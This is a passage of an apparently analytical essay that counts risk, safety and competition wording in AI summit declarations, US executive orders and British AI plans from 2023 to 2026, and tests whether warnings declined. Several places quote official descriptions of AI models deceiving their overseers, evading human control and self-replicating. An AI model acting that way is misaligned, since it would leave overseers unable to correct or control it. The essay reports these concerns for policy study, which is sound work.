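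Uses of a word tend to cluster in particular speeches. Harris's speech alone could make "existential" look common in 2023, which is a reason to report how many speeches use the word as well as how often it appears. Missing texts can further distort a small collection. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) could retrieve only 17.5% of the AI news articles they identified for *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, because of paywalls, missing pages and similar obstacles. Speeches can also become unavailable if a new government takes down its predecessor's website.

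Negotiated declarations need different treatment because diplomats argue over single words and may have removed a word on purpose. Earlier drafts or the negotiators' accounts can show whether they did.

### Genre, translation and the starting date

A safety summit's declaration and an economic strategy have different purposes, so comparing them does not isolate change over time. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* notes that national strategies often state aspirations beyond what governments can soon carry out, and this inflates talk of growth and leadership in any year. It is better to compare a strategy with the same government's previous strategy, and a declaration with an earlier declaration.

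Translation also requires care. Wasil and Durgin searched Chinese statements for Chinese terms for existential risk and alignment instead of translating an English list. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) analyses speeches from European Parliament debates about AI in six languages, without translating them. Researchers who must rely on translations can at least compare the changes within each language rather than the levels, which may differ for purely linguistic reasons.

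The choice of starting date may matter most, because 2023 was a peak. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) finds that even in OpenAI's own texts, "safety" terms rose five-fold in 2023–2024 and became associated with risk and governance. Some decline is likely after any exceptional year. Suppose a government's yearly rates from 2021 to 2025 were 1, 1, 5, 3 and 2. An analyst who started in 2023 would report a 60% fall, while one who started in 2021 would report that the rate had doubled. Both would be right, so a fair account gives the rate for every year.

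### How strong the verb is

A count also misses changes in commitment. "We resolve to prevent loss of control" and "we note concerns about loss of control" each contain one mechanism term, but the second promises nothing. A rough scale for the verbs in declarations would be:

| Verb | What the signatories do |
|---|---|
| resolve, commit | State an intention to act |
| affirm, reaffirm | Adopt a statement as their own position |
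| recognise, acknowledge | Accept that something is so |
| note, take note of | Mention it without approving or disapproving |

The lowest step has an official definition. In *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (September 2001), the UN General Assembly reiterated that both terms are neutral and "constitute neither approval nor disapproval". "Affirm" is considerably stronger. For instance, the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration affirm that developers of frontier AI are responsible for the safety of their systems, as Christodorescu and colleagues record.

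Ordinary English is an unreliable guide to the strength of official wording. OrissaPost reported from the Glasgow climate talks that diplomats treat "requests" as stronger than "urges". "Shall" normally creates an obligation in a treaty, but the qualified form "shall endeavour" may not, according to *Decoding UNFCCC Language* (2025), a University of Bath guide to the wording of UN climate agreements. Negotiators exploit these differences. Susan Biniaz, a veteran US climate negotiator, catalogued nearly 30 pages of examples of such drafting techniques, including verbs chosen to avoid legal commitments, according to Grist's *Phaseout or phasedown?*

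Gruenberg's *An Analysis of United Nations Security Council Resolutions* set a precedent when it classified the emotive and instructive wording of resolutions by strength to compare how the Council treated different countries. For AI declarations, reporting the verbs themselves is safer than scoring them, since nobody knows whether "resolve" is two or five times as strong as "note". The verb's object also matters, because resolving to hold another meeting commits a government to less than affirming that it must keep AI under human control.

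### A checklist for claims of decline

1. Which words or passages did the analyst count, and did anyone read them in context?
2. Is the figure a raw count, a rate or a share, and what is it divided by?
3. Did the total amount of official writing about AI grow over the same period?
4. Are the same people or bodies speaking at both dates? If not, how much of the fall is turnover?
5. How many documents and how many uses does the figure rest on, and would one more use change the conclusion?
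6. Are the texts of the same kind, written for similar purposes and in the same language?
7. Does the decline remain if the series starts before 2023, and what happens after it ends?
8. If people or a language model classified the passages, how well did they agree on the hard cases?
9. Did the concern move to another name, such as "security", or did the verb attached to it become weaker?

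## Summit declarations from Bletchley to Paris, word by word

Summit declarations avoid several of the problems on that checklist. Governments negotiated them for one series of meetings, published them in English and kept them short enough to read in full. The first four summits produced five main texts: the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the Seoul Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, the Paris statement of February 2025 and the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. Two texts from the autumn of 2026, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, came from outside the series but can extend it because they cover the same subject.

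### The count

The figures below cover the body of each text, excluding titles, headings, footnotes, annexes and lists of signatories. "Risk" includes the plural and compounds such as "risk-based". "Safety" includes names such as "AI Safety Summit" but not related words such as "safe". The explicit and mechanism terms are those listed earlier.

The wording comes from official copies. For Bletchley and Seoul, these are *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which includes the ministers' text. The Paris text is the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, and the New Delhi text is the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs. Each cell gives the number of uses, with the rate per 1,000 words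 in brackets.

| Text | Words | Risk | Safety | Explicit terms | Mechanism terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 1,135 | 18 (15.9) | 12 (10.6) | 1 (0.9) | 0 |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 682 | 4 (5.9) | 8 (11.7) | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 1,771 | 22 (12.4) | 20 (11.3) | 0 | 3 (1.7) |
| Paris, February 2025 | 793 | 1 (1.3) | 4 (5.0) | 0 | 0 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 891 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
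| Call for Control, September 2026 | 238 | 5 (21.0) | 3 (12.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 877 | 13 (14.8) | 4 (4.6) | 0 | 3 (3.4) |

Of the seven texts, only the Bletchley declaration contains an explicit term for catastrophic risk, the word "catastrophic". None of the seven contains "extinction" or "existential", so the summit series never used the vocabulary of the Center for AI Safety's statement.

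Small changes to the counting rule would change some of these numbers. Without "risk-based", Bletchley has 17 uses of "risk" and the Seoul leaders' text only two. The Seoul leaders also attached a statement on safety science that uses "safety" 14 times, and including it would raise their rate for that word well above Bletchley's. Word totals depend on how numbers and hyphens are counted. The columnist Olson put the Paris statement at 799 words instead of 793, but the difference has no practical effect on its rates.

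### Which differences are too large for chance

With counts this small, it helps to ask how often luck alone would produce a given gap. Suppose the drafters at Bletchley and Paris had been equally inclined to write "risk". The Paris statement makes up 41% of the two texts' combined length, so it should have received about eight of the 19 uses. It has one. The probability of its getting one or none is:

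0.589¹⁹ + (19 × 0.411 × 0.589¹⁸) ≈ 0.0006

That is about one chance in 1,650. The same calculation for other pairs gives these results:

| Comparison | Uses | Probability of a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| "Risk", Bletchley to Paris 2025 | 18 to 1 | 0.06% |
| "Risk", Seoul ministers to Paris 2025 | 22 to 1 | 0.2% |
| "Risk", Bletchley to Seoul leaders | 18 to 4 | 4% |
| "Safety", Bletchley to Paris 2025 | 12 to 4 | 14% |
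| "Safety", Paris 2025 to New Delhi | 4 to 0 | 5% |
| "Safety", Bletchley to New Delhi | 12 to 0 | 0.1% |
| "Catastrophic", Bletchley to Paris 2025 | 1 to 0 | 59% |
| "Risk", New Delhi to Paris Declaration 2026 | 0 to 13 | 0.01% |

Use of the word "risk" clearly fell between Bletchley and Paris, then rose again in 2026. The fall in "safety" becomes clear only at New Delhi. The two results near 5% are weak evidence, especially in a table with eight comparisons.

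The disappearance of "catastrophic" is not evidence of anything by itself. A word that occurs only once across the two texts would fall in the longer one 59% of the time by chance. Negotiators may still have left "catastrophic" out of later texts on purpose.

The calculation assumes that each use of "risk" is independent of the others, but ten of Bletchley's 18 uses are in just two paragraphs. If each of those paragraphs counted as a single use, the comparison with Paris would be ten to one, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The conclusion still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the first calculation.

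### Seoul dropped "catastrophic" and became more specific

The Bletchley Declaration's strongest sentence refers to a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration asserts this outright instead of noting or recognising it, which was unusual for a text that both the United States and China had to accept. It doesn't describe the catastrophe, but it mentions misuse and problems of control as possible causes, and cybersecurity and biotechnology as fields of special concern.

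Six months later the ministers in Seoul replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", which they used eight times. They also went into much more detail about what they feared:

- A model could help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could "evade human oversight" by getting around safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by replicating and adapting itself without human approval.
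- Highly capable AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could be misused or misaligned.

The text's three mechanism terms all come from these passages. The ministers also linked the first danger to existing law, citing the chemical and biological weapons conventions and a UN Security Council resolution.

They then set out to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They aimed to develop proposals before the summit in France. The Bletchley Declaration had set a less concrete agenda of identifying shared risks and building "risk-based policies", and allowed each country to go about this in its own way.

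The Seoul ministers' statement was therefore an advance on Bletchley in substance, although a search for explicit terms alone would show a decline. "Severe" is vaguer than "catastrophic", but the ministers described loss of control more precisely, as a model deceiving its overseers and copying itself without permission, where Bletchley referred to "unintended issues of control". The ministers hedged by writing that such risks "could be posed", but Bletchley's drafters had hedged too.

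The leaders' declaration from the same summit is much milder. In it, safety, innovation and inclusivity are "interrelated goals", and the most capable models come up only in a sentence about the responsibility of the organisations that build them. Anyone who treats the leaders' text as "the Seoul declaration" and ignores the ministers' text will date the decline in warnings one summit too early.

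### What the Paris statement kept and left out

The Paris statement of February 2025 uses "safety" four times. The word appears once in a list of topics for global reflection that also includes gender equality and intellectual property, once in the phrase "Trust and Safety", and twice in a sentence praising the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The only "risks" the statement mentions are those of AI "to information integrity", which means disinformation and similar problems.

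The wording settles most of the disagreement between Scott and Caroli about the Paris texts. Safety was in the text, as Scott wrote, but mainly as a value to endorse and a past achievement to commend. Caroli's impression for CSIS that the concept of AI safety had disappeared is therefore literally wrong, but it is close to right about the dangers of the most capable models. "Frontier" occurs eight times in the Bletchley Declaration and never in the Paris statement, which also has no sentence about misuse for weapons, deception or human control.

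The verb that leaders used for voluntary commitments didn't weaken between Seoul and Paris. The leaders in Seoul wrote only that they "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments", even though companies made those commitments at that summit. In Paris, the signatories wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched" at the earlier summits. The verb expresses no approval, as the General Assembly's definition of "notes" implies. An analysis by Diplo, an organisation that trains diplomats, on the website of eTrade for all described the Paris wording as falling "just short of ignoring" the commitments.

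However, the final text dropped a planned promise. Hersey (2025) reported in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* that in an early draft, seen by the regulatory news service MLex, the governments promised "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on those commitments. Hersey also noted that the final text omitted the work of the network of AI safety institutes, which the Seoul leaders had supported. The Seoul thresholds are missing too.

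The surviving drafts show roughly when the drafters made these cuts. *Leaked*, a report in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reproduced a version dated 30 January. Its safety paragraph is identical to the final one, as is the safety paragraph in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy sent to delegations on 7 February. The drafters had settled the safety wording at least eleven days before the summit opened, so events at the summit can't explain it.

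France's own preferences may explain why the Paris statement left out existential risk. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for the French government, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", Transformer reported. The other possible explanation is American pressure. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for a British defence institute, repeats a report in The Times that the United States had insisted on no references to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text refers to both the environment and the UN, so if the United States did set those conditions, the hosts met only the one on existential risk, which matched Bouverot's existing view.

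### New Delhi

Anda Bologa observed in a comparison published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that neither "risk" nor "safety" appears in the New Delhi declaration. The full text confirms this, and "safe" is also missing.

The nearest thing to a warning is half a sentence under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". It resembles a sentence in the Bletchley Declaration closely enough to allow a comparison word by word, whether or not the drafters had the older text in front of them:

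| | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "we affirm" | "Noting" |
| Activity | "deepening our understanding" | "deepening our understanding" |
| Object | "these potential risks" and actions to address them | "the potential security aspects" |
| Judgement | "especially urgent" | "remains important" |

Every part of the wording except the activity became weaker. The change from "risks" to "security aspects" was more than relabelling, because the declaration shows no sign of the old concern. It names no misuse, no failure of control and no kind of model that might be dangerous. CEPA quoted the phrase as "potential security aspects remain important", which slightly overstates it, because the signatories said only that it was important to understand those aspects.

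The rest of the declaration commits its signatories to very little. They "take note" of seven initiatives and documents, including a charter on access to AI and a playbook on workforce training. "Voluntary" occurs ten times, three of them in the phrase "voluntary and non-binding". At Bletchley, governments had written "we resolve" four times, but mostly to cooperate, support research and keep talking. The New Delhi declaration uses weak verbs for development and skills as much as for security, so they reflect a loose agreement overall rather than a particular neglect of safety.

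### Innovation rose early and competition hardly appeared

Diplo wrote that "safety" and "risk" dominated Bletchley and Seoul, while Paris emphasised "innovation", "governance" and the "public good". This is right about "risk" at Bletchley and in the Seoul ministers' statement, but the other claims need some correction.

"Innovation" occurs three times in the Paris statement and "safety" four times. The rate of "innovation" per 1,000 words was 1.8 at Bletchley, 4.4 in the Seoul leaders' text, 4.0 in the Seoul ministers' text, 3.8 in Paris and 3.4 in New Delhi. On these small counts, the rate rose at Seoul, when safety was still prominent, and did not rise further. "Governance" went from one use at Bletchley to six in the Seoul leaders' text and five in Paris. The exact phrase "public good" occurs once at Bletchley and once in Paris, where it is part of "digital public goods". Diplo's claim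 is better supported if "public interest" counts as the same idea, since that phrase occurs five times in Paris and never at Bletchley.

The seven texts contain almost no competition language. The only term from the competition list that appears in any of them is "sovereignty", which the New Delhi signatories used once, in a promise to respect the sovereignty of nations. Diplo also saw AI sovereignty in the Paris statement's clause that countries must have "ownership of their transition strategies", but that clause concerns development policy and doesn't mention rivals.

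In the declarations, wording about access, development, energy and jobs took the space that warnings had occupied. Governments didn't write about competing with each other in the text they signed together, although the claim that competition had replaced safety was easy to believe in Paris, where Macron announced €109 billion of investment and the European Commission a €200 billion fund. A government is unlikely to use a joint declaration to say that it means to beat the other signatories, so any growth in competition language has to be looked for in documents that governments write alone.

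### Who signed

The signatories changed from text to text, which could explain part of the change in wording. The last column below shows how many of the 28 states at Bletchley also signed each later text.

| Text | Signatories | US | China | UK | Bletchley states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | 28 |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 states and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | 10 |
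| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | 25 |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | 22 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | 26 |
| Call for Control, at launch | 20 states and the European Commission | No | No | No | 10 |
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | 9 states | No | No | Yes | 5 |

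Published signatory totals differ for some of these statements. For Paris, CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, one more than the Canadian government's list. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 entries because it includes organizations such as the OECD and the company Hugging Face and lists Estonia twice. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024 and isn't among the 28.

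CSIS reported a drop from 29 signatories at Bletchley to 11 at Seoul, but that compares a declaration by a broad group with a statement by a smaller one. The ten states and the EU in the Seoul leaders' group had already met without China on the second day at Bletchley, where they discussed the testing of models with companies, according to *Safety Testing* (2023). The Seoul ministers' statement is the better match for the Bletchley declaration. Of the Bletchley signatories, only Brazil, China and Ireland were missing from it, and Mexico and New Zealand were added.

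Changing membership explains little of the decline, since 21 of the Bletchley states also signed both the Paris and New Delhi texts. Larger groups didn't always produce milder texts. At Seoul, the 28 signatories of the ministers' statement agreed on far more detail about danger than the 11 in the leaders' group. China's presence didn't rule out strong wording, because China endorsed the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley.

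The host and the agenda seem to matter more than turnover among the signatories, who stayed largely the same while the drafters changed. Britain circulated a text about safety, while France and India circulated texts about adoption and development. Most governments signed whatever text the host could get agreed.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

The two most prominent refusals to sign the Paris statement came from countries that had led the earlier summits. The British government cited national security and "global governance", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) records that its spokesperson also said the initiative was not in the country's interest. Diplo suggested that Britain had staked much of its digital diplomacy on AI safety and was uneasy about a process that had moved on from it.

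Another possibility is that Britain didn't want to stand apart from the new American administration. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, told Transformer that signing such a draft would not be in the administration's interests. If the US declined, he said, Britain "should strongly consider also declining".

Britain's later conduct suggests that the stated reason wasn't the whole explanation. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less about danger than the Paris text and only two passing references to security. The Paris statement's limited scope wasn't new either, since a footnote restricted it to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits". But officials may simply have thought that refusing to sign would be more useful in 2025, when the future of the summit series was in doubt.

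The American decision is more consistent. The United States reportedly disliked the language on multilateralism and diversity, and Torchio adds that it also objected to references to existential risk and to a role for the UN. The Paris statement refers to the General Assembly, gender equality and linguistic diversity. The New Delhi declaration, which the United States endorsed, mentions none of these and stresses that everything is voluntary.

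The final Paris text didn't mention existential risk, so existential risk can't have been a reason for refusing to sign it. The refusals are therefore little evidence of how the two governments viewed catastrophe. They did change who was bound by the text. It had the fewest warnings of any statement up to that point, and the country with the leading AI companies hadn't signed it.

RUSI reported that several other countries from the Bletchley process had refused to sign. The lists show four more absences (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye), but a country may be missing because it refused, decided late or sent a delegation without authority to sign.

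### Was the change a gain or a loss?

Some observers welcomed the outcome in Paris. Diplo called it "not a step back but a leap forward", since governments had turned from speculative long-term dangers to jobs, innovation and the public good. In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, three Oxford specialists in AI ethics and law, called the move away from rhetoric about existential threats a "welcome shift". An article in Tech Policy Press went further and described the United States' and Britain's decision not to sign as a missed chance to make "the marginalization of speculative AI risks" more secure.

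Their case depends on the beliefs that catastrophe is too unlikely or too distant to deserve a summit, and that attention to it had crowded out harms that people already suffer. The summit texts give mixed support for the second belief. Paris added substance on work, energy, consumers and market concentration. But Bletchley's signatories had listed fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection among the matters that need to be addressed, and "fairness", "bias" and "privacy" don't appear in the Paris statement. Tech Policy Press described Seoul as concerned with safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns", although the ministers there wrote separate sections on innovation and inclusivity.

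Critics thought the Paris summit had wasted a forum for addressing extreme risks. Writing for RUSI, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Bletchley had complemented the UN, the OECD and the G20, which were already working on the wider social questions. On that view, broadening the agenda duplicated their work and left no comparable meeting for the most extreme dangers. He added that discussion of present-day harms was "notably muted" in Paris. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

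The article exaggerated when it said that the Paris summit ignored the earlier promises "entirely", since the signatories did at least note the companies' commitments. But it was right about the governments' own promise to work on thresholds, which was due by that summit and isn't mentioned in the Paris text.

Both sides accepted that the emphasis had changed but disagreed about how much danger there was. Readers who think loss of control is a serious prospect within a few years will regard the missing thresholds as the main fact about Paris, while others will be more interested in whether the observatories on jobs and energy produced results. Word counts can't resolve this disagreement, but they do weaken the idea that the declarations simply replaced remote harms with present ones.

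Ó hÉigeartaigh also advised against trying to restore Bletchley's goals at the next summit. He preferred separate processes for safety and security, and he thought a major incident might make governments take the risks more seriously.

### The warnings return in autumn 2026

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models uses "risk" at a rate of 21 per 1,000 words, the highest in the series, but the text has only 238 words and uses the word five times. The signatories cited recent incidents and wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". No earlier text in the series states this demand as plainly. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

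The Call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Stanciuc gave 21 countries and the European Commission, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

In February, sixteen of those 20 countries had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not use the word "risk". The text they signed in September uses it repeatedly. Their alarm may have grown in between, perhaps because of the incidents they cited. But the texts also had different purposes. The New Delhi summit was about the benefits of AI, whereas Norway and Finland wrote a short appeal about control and invited others to join. Only governments that already agreed needed to sign the appeal, so its wording did not have to satisfy the rest.

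The Paris Declaration of November 2026 can be compared more closely with the February 2025 statement, because Macron hosted both meetings and six states (Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway) signed both texts. The word "risk" appears once in the 2025 statement and 13 times in the 2026 declaration, a difference that would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. The declaration's three mechanism terms (CBRN, misalignment and loss of control) all appear in one sentence about evaluating models.

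"Safety" occurs four times in each text, at a slightly lower rate in the 2026 one, so counting that word alone would not reveal the return of the warnings.

The promises are firmer too. "Commit" or "committed" occurs nine times as a verb. The developers who signed promised to build ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the parties agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations. Phrases such as "where appropriate" soften several of these promises. The opening paragraph is about economic, scientific and social progress, and the text, much like the Bletchley Declaration, places its warning within an argument for adoption.

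Far fewer governments signed it. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. An early report, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), listed six states and ten companies, with the Japanese firm Sakana AI as the tenth. The text is called a "Declaration" on the Dutch government's website and a "Call" in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

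After 2023, no summit text had both broad support and a strong warning. Ninety states accepted the New Delhi text, which contained no warnings, while nine accepted a text that named loss of control. Only the Bletchley declaration contained a strong warning and was signed by both the United States and China, and it required very little of them.

The plan for thresholds remains unfinished, although the Seoul ministers had hoped for proposals by February 2025. The Call describes thresholds as something a future institution would monitor, and the Paris Declaration doesn't mention them. Stanciuc noted that the declaration's signatories had not agreed on any shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

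## National strategies and executive orders

Governments write freely about their rivals in their own strategies and orders but hardly mention them in joint declarations. The national texts tend to mention leadership or competitiveness in any year, so frequent mentions in 2025 are weak evidence of a change unless they are compared with earlier texts.

### Competition in the first strategies

More than 60 countries had published an AI strategy by 2025. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) describes three waves of these strategies. The first began in 2017 with Canada and China and concentrated on scientific leadership and industrial competitiveness. Between 2018 and 2020, governments added ethics, skills and the use of AI in public services. From 2021 to 2025, they wrote more about managing risk and coordinating with other countries.

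On this account, competition was present from the start and attention to risk came later. But the last wave combines the 2023 peak with the two years after it, so it can't show whether risk language declined within that period. Most of what governments call risk management is also unrelated to catastrophe.

Azin and Zandhessami drew their sample from the OECD's database of AI policies. They give its size only as 15 to 20 strategies, so a single country accounts for five to seven percentage points of any result. They studied how well governments' goals matched their spending and rules, not how wording changed over time. The most coherent strategies tied economic competitiveness closely to funding for innovation, while ethical goals often lacked matching regulation.

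*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a 2026 study of strategies from 13 African countries, found that governments consistently presented AI as a driver of development and wrote little about severe risks. Because those governments had no warnings to withdraw, including them in a worldwide average would hide much of any change among the few countries that did issue warnings.

The countries that led the 2023 discussions had already used competition language before then. Trump's first executive order on AI, in February 2019, was titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and Britain's 2021 AI strategy aimed to make the country an AI superpower. Competition language therefore wasn't new after 2023, but it may have become more common or displaced warnings that governments had added in the meantime.

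### Three American texts

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the Bletchley summit. Trump revoked it by executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Three days later he signed another, Executive Order 14179, which set a new AI policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for carrying it out. They published America's AI Action Plan that July.

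The three texts open differently. In *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden wrote that AI "holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril" and that his administration placed "the highest urgency" on governing it safely and responsibly. The single-sentence policy clause in Trump's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) commits the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance".

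The table compares the statements of purpose and policy in the two orders (sections 1 and 2 of each) with the introduction to the Action Plan, leaving out headings. Competition language includes related words such as "competitor", "dominant" and "won". It excludes "lead" and "leader" because the Action Plan uses "led by" dozens of times to assign tasks to agencies. Word totals are approximate, and the figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words.

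| Opening passage | Words | Explicit terms | Mechanism terms | "Risk" | Competition language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | 1,540 | 0 | 0 | 15 (10) | 9 (6) |
| Trump's order, January 2025 | 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (30) |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | 640 | 0 | 0 | 1 (2) | 16 (25) |

Competition terms were at least four times as frequent in both Trump texts as in Biden's order. The rate for Trump's January order is based on only four words, but the difference between Biden's order and the Action Plan is statistically significant (p < 0.001).

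The contrast is sharper in context. Six of Biden's nine competition terms concern rivalry between companies, as in "dominant firms" and "market competition". Two others are in sentences that define American leadership as including safeguards as well as technology. The last is in a promise to promote AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". In the Action Plan's introduction, nearly all the competition terms are about beating other countries.

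The Action Plan's competition terms are concentrated in its introduction, which contains 16 of the 31 in the main text. The other 15 appear in the next 21 pages, which deal mostly with permits, power supply, training and government purchasing. Quoting only the introduction exaggerates how much of the plan is about competition.

The explicit terms show no decline at all, because the opening of Biden's order had none to lose. Its purpose clause lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weakened competition and risks to national security. The order's description of extreme danger comes later, in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". That is a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's officials gave three examples:

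- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Only the first contains a term from the mechanism list, but the third clearly describes how people might lose control of a model. The definition also had legal consequences, because the order required developers of the largest such models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government.

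The change of president makes it hard to tell how much of the difference is due to turnover. Each president's own wording also appears to have changed. Biden put "leadership" in the title of a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024 and of an order on AI infrastructure in January 2025. Trump wrote of leadership in 2019 and of dominance in 2025. A few titles are weak evidence, but they suggest that American competition language was already becoming more common before Trump returned.

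### What the Action Plan kept and dropped

The Action Plan says that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and names cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It assigns the testing of such models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It also combines the language of risk with that of competition, arguing that because America leads in AI, the risks found in American models are likely to preview what its adversaries will soon have.

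The biosecurity section of America's AI Action Plan has some of the firmest wording in the document. It warns that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". It recommends that every institution receiving federal research funds buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The plan calls for the government to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

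The Action Plan acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this can make a model's behaviour hard to predict. It proposed research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control systems and resistance to attack. Researchers who fear loss of control have asked for much the same work, but the plan's stated reason was that unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence and other fields "where lives are at stake", not that they might escape their operators' control.

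The whole text contains no explicit terms and two mechanism terms, both of which are the abbreviation for chemical, biological and similar weapons. "Safety" occurs once, in "safety-critical". "Risk" occurs 15 times, as often as in the first two sections of Biden's order alone. "Alignment" refers to agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, to the coordination of workforce investments and to allies' export controls. It never refers to whether a model has the aims its developers intended. In the introduction, "dangerous" describes the Biden administration's actions.

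The Action Plan therefore keeps Biden's warnings about misuse but drops the warning that a model might deceive its overseers. The change goes beyond wording, because the obligation on developers is also weaker. Biden had ordered them to report their tests, while the plan proposes evaluations "in partnership with" them. The plan also discards several social harms that Biden had stressed, telling the government's standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

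### What companies told the White House

Before writing the Action Plan, the White House asked for public comments and received more than 10,000. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, an article by the law professor Gilad Abiri, quotes two of the company submissions, both dated 13 March 2025. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy decisions. Abiri argues that officials and companies use the race with China to make regulation look like a strategic mistake.

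The quotations fit this argument, but Abiri chose them to illustrate it, so they aren't evidence of how common such language was among 10,000 comments. The leading companies also didn't all write in the same way. In its submission, Anthropic urged the government to build its capacity to test models for national security risks. The Action Plan recommends this, along with tighter export controls on chips.

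Trump had made AI dominance national policy seven weeks before OpenAI and Google wrote their submissions, so the companies may have shaped the plan's details, but its central aim was already settled. Both knew who would be reading, and their wording may reflect that audience more than what they feared. Altman had signed the extinction statement less than two years earlier, but a company that wants lighter regulation has little reason to begin by repeating it.

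### Britain's risk papers and its growth plan

In late October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the British government published a discussion paper, *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*. It sorted the dangers into harms to society, misuse and loss of control, so one of the mechanism terms was a main category. A companion paper from the Government Office for Science, on risks up to 2030, reported that many experts thought an existential threat very unlikely, but it concluded that the evidence was insufficient to rule one out. A careful coder would record that passage as noting the danger rather than asserting it.

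The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is a plan for growth, which Starmer's government had requested from Matt Clifford, an investor who had been Sunak's representative in preparing the Bletchley summit. Most of its 50 recommendations concern computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in public services, and one proposes a new unit to strengthen Britain's "sovereign" position in AI. Clifford had not obviously changed his mind about the risks, since he also recommended that the government keep supporting the AI Safety Institute and expand its research.

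Comparing the risk papers directly with Clifford's plan would therefore measure a difference in genre. The plan's natural predecessor is the National AI Strategy of 2021, which was also mostly about growth. On this view, the government added the risk papers for the summit, and British economic strategy sounded much the same before and after them. But the government still chose what to publish. In 2023 it published, under its own name, a detailed account of how people might lose control of AI, and its main AI document of early 2025 was mostly about growth.

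### Did the safety institutes change more than their names?

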